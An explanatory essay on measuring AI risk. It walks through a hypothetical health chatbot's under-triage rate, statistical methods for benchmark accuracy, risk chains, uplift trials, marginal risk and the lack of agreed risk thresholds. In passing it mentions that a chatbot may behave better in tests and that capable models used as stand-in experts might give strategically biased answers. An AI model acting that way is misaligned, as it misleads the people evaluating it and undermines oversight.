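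Comparisons between laboratories also depend on shared definitions. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found published under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The team with the lowest rate counted only harmful cases as under-triage, which may explain some of the gap.

The international network tries to make tests more comparable by having testers follow the same practices. CAISI founded it in November 2024, and its members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The members published the practices they had agreed on in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full guide followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. Under the guide, testers should use the same scoring criteria and graders for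 every model, and record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings and the complete logs. Recording the company matters because the same model can perform worse on one provider's computers than on another's.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026 and described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide does not cover interpreting results or testing what models tend to do, which includes measuring the under-triage rate. Most of the guide's advice on graders and logs would still help the chatbot's testers.

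Publishing a test's questions makes it easier for other laboratories to repeat the test, but it also makes contamination more likely. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an argument from Canada's AI safety institute that testers should explain their aims and methods openly while withholding sensitive datasets. This seems a sensible compromise for triage too, as long as a few trusted laboratories can run the hidden questions independently.

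Better laboratory practice would still not show how a test score relates to what happens to patients. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* sets out five principles from the UK's national metrology institute, including a shift from measuring models to measuring effects in the real world.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time testers run it. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on the larger set could reasonably be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

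*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. People who report a single percentage often do not say which one they mean. The chatbot's developer needs the generalised figure, because users will not describe exactly the same emergencies as the test.

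The report recommends a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model. It is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as the ability of each AI model under test, with random effects, such as the difficulty of questions drawn from a larger set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, uses a simple version. With AI models in place of reviewers, and questions in place of papers, it becomes

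logit(P(yᵢⱼ = 1)) = βⱼ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The symbols mean the following:

- yᵢⱼ is the result when model j attempts question i: 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- P(yᵢⱼ = 1) is the probability of a correct answer.
- logit(P) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). It turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value.
- βⱼ is the ability of model j, expressed as its log-odds of success on a question of typical difficulty.
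- uᵢ is the easiness of question i compared with a typical one. It is negative for hard questions.
- N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². A larger σ² means that the questions differ more in difficulty.

Suppose a model has an ability of β = 2. On a typical question, where u = 0, its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. On a hard question with u = −2, its chance is 50%. Its generalised accuracy is its average chance of success over the whole distribution of questions. If σ = 2, this is about 78%, which is below 88% because hard questions reduce the chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

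Unlike a simple average, the method accounts for how hard each question is. If nearly every model fails a question, it is probably hard, and failing it is weaker evidence that any one model is poor. Testers can also add effects for other features of a test. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on mass-casualty simulations, put each question to each model in nine ways, combining three kinds of prompt with three kinds of syntax. Its mixed model had random effects for both the question and the syntax.

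Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report* summarises the results. The mixed model's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from averaging but had narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who chose the higher scorer in such a pair might find that its lead disappeared on a new set of questions.

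Many testers use a shortcut to calculate uncertainty, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for random variation in the choice of questions when the benchmark's questions are fixed.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to which questions the models got wrong. A health chatbot's developer should therefore be wary of relying on doctors to guess which emergencies will be hard for the chatbot.

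Models had almost the same average score, roughly 83%, on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task was reading simple tables about penguins, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin question, but their success also varied more from question to question than it did on the logic task. This is the difference between failing at particular tasks and failing unpredictably, which Rabanser and colleagues measured for AI agents.

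The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as question difficulty following a normal distribution. Testers can check some of these against the data. The statistical model cannot correct for a poor choice of questions, because generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark contains only exam questions, even a very precise estimate applies only to exam questions.

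### How precise the chatbot's result is

Suppose the developer tests the hypothetical health chatbot on 1,000 emergency cases, and doctors find that it fails to advise urgent care in 20 of them. The measured under-triage rate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2.0%. If the 1,000 cases are independent, the developer can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works better for small percentages than simply adding and subtracting a margin:

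interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, 0.02, n is the number of cases, 1,000, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

But the cases may not be independent. Suppose the developer wrote them by describing each of 100 medical conditions in ten wordings. If the chatbot fails to recognise a burst appendix in one wording, it is more likely to miss it in the other nine. Ten results for the same condition therefore provide less information than ten results for different conditions.

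The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses how alike the results for one condition are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different conditions, and 1 if all ten wordings always give the same result. The effective sample is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of wordings for each condition. With ρ = 0.3, the calculation is

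1,000 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] = 1,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 270

Using 270 instead of 1,000 in Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 0.9% to 4.5%. The measured rate is still 2.0%, but it is a much less precise estimate of the true rate than it appeared to be with 1,000 cases. Neither interval accounts for a faulty grader, leaked questions or a chatbot that behaves better in tests. Those problems can shift the result, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not reveal them.

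Real results can be even more alike than this. One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes described a patient with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it did so in none of the 16. Within each group, testing all 16 versions gave no more information than testing one would have.

Their headline under-triage rate of 52% has the same weakness. The 64 emergency responses came from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses but 5 of the 32 for ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate to 17%. The study is good evidence that the tool handled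 one kind of asthma attack badly, but two conditions are far too few to estimate how often it misses emergencies.

The chatbot's developer could narrow the interval by testing more conditions, but adding more wordings of each condition would hardly help. Using 100 wordings for each of the 100 conditions would raise the effective sample only from 270 to about 326, and the developer would have to grade 10,000 cases. Testing 200 conditions in ten wordings each would raise it to about 540 with only 2,000 cases to grade.

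## Turning test results into an estimate of harm

An under-triage rate of 2% describes the chatbot's answers but does not measure risk. Two hospitals could offer the same chatbot, with the same rate, and run very different risks. If one offers it to students with sports injuries and the other to people recovering from heart surgery, a missed emergency is much more likely to kill someone at the second hospital.

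*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. How much harm a capability causes also depends on who uses it, what they do with it and what defences are in place.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standards organisations follow define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A developer using ISO 31000's definition might record the risk of a lawsuit after a patient's death, but under Guide 51's it would have to record the risk of the death itself.

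### From bad advice to deaths

A risk model connects a test score to a harm. It lists the events that have to happen in between and gives each of them a probability. Nuclear engineers were already doing this in the 1970s with event trees, which start from one event and branch wherever a safeguard could stop the sequence. For an AI system, the chain usually runs from the system's behaviour, through the way people use it and the safeguards that fail, to the harm:

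expected harm = occasions × P(behaviour) × P(people act on it and nothing stops them) × P(harm follows) × severity

In the hypothetical chatbot's case, the harm is a death, so the severity is one death each time:

- 100,000 emergency conversations a year × 2% under-triaged = 2,000
- 2,000 × 25% in which the user relies on the advice = 500
- 500 × 1% in which the patient dies from the delay = 5 deaths a year

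Each probability has to apply to the people who reach that step in the chain. The 1% is the death rate among patients in cases where the user received bad advice and relied on it, which may differ from the rate among all emergency patients. Someone in crushing pain will probably call an ambulance regardless of the chatbot's answer, so the people who stay at home may have less severe emergencies, or emergencies that only look less severe. The 1% also excludes patients who would have died even with prompt care.

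Safeguards affect the second link, reliance on the chatbot's advice. If a man's wife ignores the chatbot and drives him to hospital, he has not relied on its advice. Suppose the developer displayed the emergency number beside every answer, and this halved reliance from 25% to 12.5%. The estimate would fall to 2.5 deaths a year, although the under-triage rate would still be 2%.

### Where the probabilities come from

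Risk modellers have three main sources of evidence, which Jackson and colleagues call experimental, historical and expert data. The chatbot's developer would probably need all three.

Experiments, including ordinary AI tests, can provide a figure for the first link. The developer's test gave 2%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.5%. But Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as most useful for showing that a capability exists, not how likely people are to use it or what would follow. An experiment with volunteers could help with the second link by counting how many follow the chatbot's bad advice. However, volunteers acting out a heart attack from a script risk nothing by staying at home, so a result of 25% might be compatible with anything from 10% to 50% among real patients.

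Incident records describe harm that happened, but nobody knows how much they leave out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Participants worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures, and that a record often shows that an incident occurred without showing which AI tool was involved or what it contributed. For example, a hospital may note that a stroke patient arrived six hours late but not that a chatbot had advised him to lie down. The report lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas for future work. Monitoring after release could eventually give the chatbot's developer better records of its own.

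When experiments and records don't provide enough data, modellers ask experts. In a structured elicitation, each expert gives a best estimate and a range. In the Delphi method, experts also see or discuss one another's estimates and then revise their own. Structured elicitation is slow and expensive, doesn't remove the experts' biases, and works badly if they have no data to start from. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and the behaviour of current AI systems, so some researchers use language models in place of experts. This is much cheaper, but it relies on the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give strategically biased answers.

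The chatbot's last link would depend heavily on expert judgement. A few hours' delay can be disastrous after a stroke but matter much less for a broken wrist. The developer also doesn't know exactly which emergencies its users misjudge. Suppose doctors' best estimate is 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 5%.

### Five deaths a year, or 113

The estimate varies considerably across the hypothetical ranges. The last column below shows deaths per year when one link varies and the other two stay at their best estimates.

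| Link | Best estimate | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot under-triages the emergency | 2% | 0.9–4.5% | 5 | 2.3–11.3 |
| User relies on the advice | 25% | 10–50% | 5 | 2–10 |
| Patient dies from the delay | 1% | 0.2–5% | 25 | 1–25 |

The chain gives about 0.2 deaths a year, or roughly one every five or six years, with every link at its lowest value, and about 113 a year with every link at its highest. The high estimate is 625 times the low one. The last link accounts for a factor of 25, as much as the other two links combined (5 × 5).

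More testing of the chatbot would therefore not narrow the estimate much. Even a perfect test that fixed the under-triage rate at exactly 2% would leave a range of 0.4 to 50 deaths. Fixing the last link at exactly 1% would leave a range of 0.9 to 22.5. A developer with money for one more study should spend it on finding out what happens to patients who get care late.

The range of 0.2 to 113 is also wider than it needs to be if the three links are independent, because all three are unlikely to be at their worst together. Modellers usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each link, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to find how often each total occurs. The chatbot's total can be calculated directly, without a simulation, if each range is a 95% interval and each link follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve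 on a scale where doubling and halving are equal steps). The total then has a median of 4.5 deaths and a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 32. The last link accounts for two-thirds of the variance on that scale. The mean is about 7.5 deaths, higher than the original estimate of 5, because a small chance of a very high total raises the average.

The narrower interval depends on the links being independent. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, although the assumption is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a risk model gains parameters, since five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45. The chatbot's links could easily be related. Suppose its users describe subtler emergencies than the developer expected, such as heart attacks that feel like indigestion. The chatbot would miss more of them, users would find its reassurance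 easier to believe, and the delays might be longer and more often fatal. All three estimates would then be too low, and the high end of the wider range would become more plausible.

The chain also covers only one way the chatbot can kill somebody, and leaves out others, such as wrong doses. Participants in the workshop likewise said that AI risk models in general cover only some of the possible scenarios, and so may work as lower bounds on the total risk.

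### Uplift studies

Some links depend on whether an AI system changes what people manage to do. This change is called uplift, and researchers usually measure it with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to a group that can use the system or a control group that can't, and compare the groups on an outcome chosen in advance. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in outcome is more likely to come from the AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues' study of medical advice was such a trial.

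Uplift can be a benefit, but safety researchers mostly want to know whether AI helps people do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a large trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

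The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after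 the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Measuring a different outcome can give a very different estimate. In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Their tasks took place on a computer and required no manual laboratory skill. The models alone often did better than novices using them. The two results are compatible, but a modeller who used the figure of 4.16 for a link about laboratory work would probably overstate the uplift from those models. The figure from Hong and colleagues, however, may understate the uplift from current models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

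Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the weaknesses of uplift studies. One weakness is that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. They also have to choose a few ways of causing the harm to test, and finding no uplift in those is little evidence about the rest. Results depend on the participants' skill with AI as well. One practitioner expected that a person who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning.

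Other problems arise while a study is running. A provider may change the model without telling the researchers, and one practitioner noticed that what appeared to be the same model was refusing more requests than before. Members of a control group can also cheat by using a chatbot, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Because participants know whether they have AI, their expectations can affect how they work.

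The results also go out of date. Testers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in about a day, but an uplift study needs new participants each time. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. The teams behind three of them did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons.

The practitioners suggested that providers keep a model fixed for the length of a study, and that research groups share libraries of tasks and agree on standard control groups. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that members of the control group who had used AI could admit it and researchers could exclude their data. These changes would make studies easier to compare, but student participants would still not behave as terrorists would. NIST released draft guidance on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking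 comments until 22 February 2027.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The estimate of 5 deaths a year doesn't show whether people would be safer without the chatbot. For that, the developer needs the marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline

Suppose, again hypothetically, that delayed care would cause 8 deaths a year if the same users relied on a search engine, and 2 if they all spoke to a nurse on a telephone line. The chatbot gets a different verdict from each comparison:

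| Baseline | Deaths in the baseline | Deaths with the chatbot | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Nurse on the telephone | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Last year's version of the chatbot | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that its chatbot saves three lives a year, and a nurses' union could object that it causes three extra deaths, because the developer is comparing it with a search engine and the union with a nurse. To predict the effect of releasing the chatbot, the best baseline is whatever its users would otherwise do. If 80% of the emergencies would go to a search engine and 20% to a nurse, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the baseline would be 6.8 deaths (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2), and the chatbot would save 1.8 lives. The chatbot might instead increase deaths, though, because the estimate of 5 deaths could be anything from 0.2 to 113. Whether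 to require the chatbot to be no worse than a nurse is a separate decision about the threshold of acceptable risk.

Baselines also move. One of the practitioners described a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes in the reference point hide a large change overall. Suppose the chatbot causes 5 deaths a year, and each new version causes one more than the last. A developer that always compared a new version with the previous one would report a marginal risk of one death each time, although annual deaths would double to 10 after five new versions. A developer that reports marginal risk should therefore also publish the total risk.

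For misuse, the usual baseline is a world without the AI system, but that baseline is becoming harder to observe. As criminals use AI more routinely, Jackson and colleagues expect researchers will struggle to find data on attacks carried out without it. Researchers may then have to rely on uplift studies with recruited participants to estimate what AI adds.

### A risk model for cyberattacks

One of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI misuse is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states, and calculated the risk of each as

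expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

They first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the four factors for a baseline in which attackers used little or no AI. To turn test scores into inputs to a risk model, they then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

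Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study. They gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates into a distribution of annual losses. Each run used a single expert's estimates for all the factors, so that one expert's pessimism about the number of attackers was not mixed with another's optimism about the damage.

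In seven of the nine scenarios, the model gave higher expected losses with the best AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The decreases in the other two scenarios are partly artefacts of how the simulated experts gave their estimates. Their ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline, which removed some of the rare but very large losses and lowered the mean.

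The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk from ransomware were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If two factors were each 70% lower, the total would be about one-eleventh as large (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

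The humans did not agree with one another either, especially about quantities. One estimated a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues did not model in detail how defenders would respond, for instance by using AI themselves, and they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions for now.

### Discipline or false precision

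Murray and colleagues argue that figures nobody should use are still worth publishing, because specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which words such as "significant uplift" do not. For example, two doctors might both call the risk at the chatbot's last link "moderate" and not notice that they disagree until one gives 0.2% and the other 5%. When they explain their figures, they find that the first was thinking of broken bones and the second of strokes. They may agree about medicine and disagree only about which emergencies the chatbot misses, which the developer can check in its test results.

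Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, add that numbers can be standardised and compared across systems. They want numbers used alongside other kinds of judgement, since a qualitative review can reveal problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. They compare this to a doctor taking a patient's pulse but also asking how the patient feels.

The objection is that a detailed calculation can look far more reliable than the guesses in it. Participants in the workshop doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may give a "false sense of accuracy". The results are also hard to check. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Modellers can test whether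 a small change in an input changes the result sharply, but a model could pass that test and still be wrong.

This is a good reason not to publish a figure such as "5 deaths a year" on its own. Piorkowski and colleagues want a difference between two scores to indicate a meaningful difference in risk. Estimates of 5 deaths for one chatbot and 6 for another would not meet that condition when each could be wrong by a factor of 20. But leaving out the numbers would hide the uncertainty about the last link without reducing it. A range, published with its assumptions, seems better than a single figure or an adjective.

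How good the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. In this chain, halving reliance on the chatbot's bad advice halves the deaths, whether the total is 0.2 or 113 a year. The developer can therefore already tell that a safeguard that does this would prevent more deaths than one that cuts reliance by a tenth. But if a regulator set a limit between 0.2 and 113 deaths a year, the developer could not tell from the full range whether the chatbot met it.

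## Why AI has no agreed threshold of acceptable risk

Even with a very good estimate, the chatbot's developer would have no generally agreed limit on deaths to meet. Governments and companies have promised thresholds for AI since 2024, and the largest developers have published many. But these thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, without specifying how much risk of harm is acceptable.

### What companies promised and what they published

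At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for measuring and managing the risks of their most advanced models. According to the UK government, each framework would set the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

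A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and none documented how it had chosen a tolerance.

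A few companies did give a severity. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But a severity is not much of a limit without a probability, because it doesn't distinguish a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 50 people (5 expected deaths a year) from a 1 in 10 million chance (0.000005 expected deaths a year).

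Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and many of the scores required judgement. It is easier to check whether a document states an accepted probability.

Three of the companies published new documents in 2026. Google DeepMind released its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI then published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU, and Anthropic released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July.

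| | Harm | Condition for going ahead | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm, for instance through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | The remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" | Not stated |
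| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm, for instance through biological weapons | There is "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause it | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's condition is nearly circular, because the remaining risk is acceptable if the company judges that safeguards have made it acceptable. To decide this, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what other companies' public models can already do. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's condition is a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

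Instead of risk thresholds, all three documents mainly use capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before the developer must add safeguards. One of OpenAI's, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Some capability thresholds include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would be met by a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

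An advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can act on them without estimating a probability of harm. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It could reach that conclusion without knowing how many attacks would follow.

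A capability is only a source of risk, so once a model crosses a capability threshold, someone still has to assess its users and safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who fills in the number under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a risk threshold. Under its Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code specify criteria for accepting "systemic" (roughly, large-scale) risks, then use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

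The companies also choose the acceptable level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires a company to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on model capabilities. This prevents a company from relaxing its tolerance just before a release because a model has done badly in tests, but two companies can still choose very different tolerances.

The code does not require numbers for risk estimates either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company can describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or give ranges for probability and damage. The code's example of a numerical estimate, "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", uses placeholders instead of figures.

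OpenAI's framework is the public summary of the one it maintains under the code, so the full version could contain figures that the public has not seen and cannot compare with another company's. The code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing for these models in August 2026.

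### What experts agree on

Experts agree more about what a good threshold would be like than about how to set one. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report a survey by researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024, 166 experts rated their agreement with up to 98 statements, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These are some of the average ratings:

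| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

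Of the 98 statements, the one saying that thresholds should be numerical drew the most neutral answers, with 32.2% of respondents neither agreeing nor disagreeing. On average, respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a system (1.22), but were neutral about a strict rule against releasing a system that exceeds its threshold (0.00). An average of zero could mean that most respondents had no strong view or that agreement and disagreement balanced out.

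The survey is a weak guide to what experts in general think. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts. Of those invited, 43.8% took part, but only 116 people finished. About 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Schuett and colleagues also point out that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that they are. Most of the companies' frameworks came out or changed after the survey, so some respondents may have since changed their minds.

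Four obstacles could explain why AI still has no agreed threshold of acceptable risk: risk estimates are poor, people disagree about whose harms and benefits count, a single model has many uses, and there is no accepted authority. One way to test each explanation is to imagine the obstacle gone and ask whether people would then agree on a threshold.

### Poor estimates of risk

Survey respondents agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and check (1.23). In a public consultation alongside the survey, one participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

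Even capability thresholds are getting harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Even if everyone knew that the hypothetical health chatbot would cause exactly 5 deaths a year, somebody would still have to decide whether 5 was too many. People can also set a limit without an estimate, just as the parent running a bath can settle on 38°C before buying a thermometer.

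Good risk estimates would expose choices that companies now make out of sight. A developer that released a medical chatbot knowing it would cause 5 deaths a year would have accepted those deaths, and patients could object to the figure. Today the developer can call the risk acceptable without revealing, or even knowing, how many deaths it has accepted. Poor estimates also give everyone a reason to put off choosing a limit, because a limit that nobody can check is of little use. They explain much of the delay, but better estimates would not determine what the limit should be.

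### Whose harms and benefits count

AI can cause economic losses, injuries, violations of rights, and gradual harms such as a loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues write that these harms may seem impossible to compare on one scale. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Some established methods let an organisation accept a new risk if it has reduced another risk by at least as much. For example, the health chatbot might save lives in villages far from a doctor but sometimes leak its users' diagnoses. Some people would accept that trade, while others would say that a company may not leak one patient's diagnosis, however many lives the chatbot saves elsewhere.

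Benefits are just as contentious. Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The survey respondents did not strongly favour any way of settling such questions. They gave similar, modest support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving.

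Disagreement about values means that some people will dislike any limit, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot has none, because societies can make decisions that some of their members oppose. Regulators have set numerical limits for nuclear power, for example, even though people have argued about it for decades. If everyone had the same values, they could probably agree on a limit for the chatbot fairly quickly, even before anyone could measure whether the chatbot met it, but setting a limit doesn't require that much agreement.

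### One model with many uses

Safety engineers normally set a limit for a particular use. Aircraft are used for flying, so a regulator can limit accidents per hour of flight. The model behind the health chatbot might also write advertisements, check contracts and control a warehouse robot, and its developer may not know about all of these uses. No single unit, like the flight hour, applies to all of them, and an error that is harmless in an advertisement could be fatal in a warehouse.

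Dividing responsibility is also difficult. Suppose a limit allowed a model to cause at most 10 deaths a year, and 20 companies each built a product on it that caused one death a year. Each product would be well under the limit, but together they would cause 20 deaths, twice what the limit allowed. Somebody would have to add up the deaths and decide which companies had to reduce theirs. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins when they build on each other's systems.

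The hypothetical chatbot has only one use, but NIST's framework would still leave the chatbot's operator to choose the risk tolerance, and the EU code would not supply a number either. The variety of AI's uses therefore explains why no single number could cover all of AI, but not why particular uses lack agreed numbers.

It also does not rule out limits on particular harms. A limit on the probability that a model helps somebody cause an epidemic could apply whether the person used a chatbot or a programming tool. Survey respondents favoured separate risk thresholds for different harms (1.22), and companies already set separate capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

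### Who could set the limit

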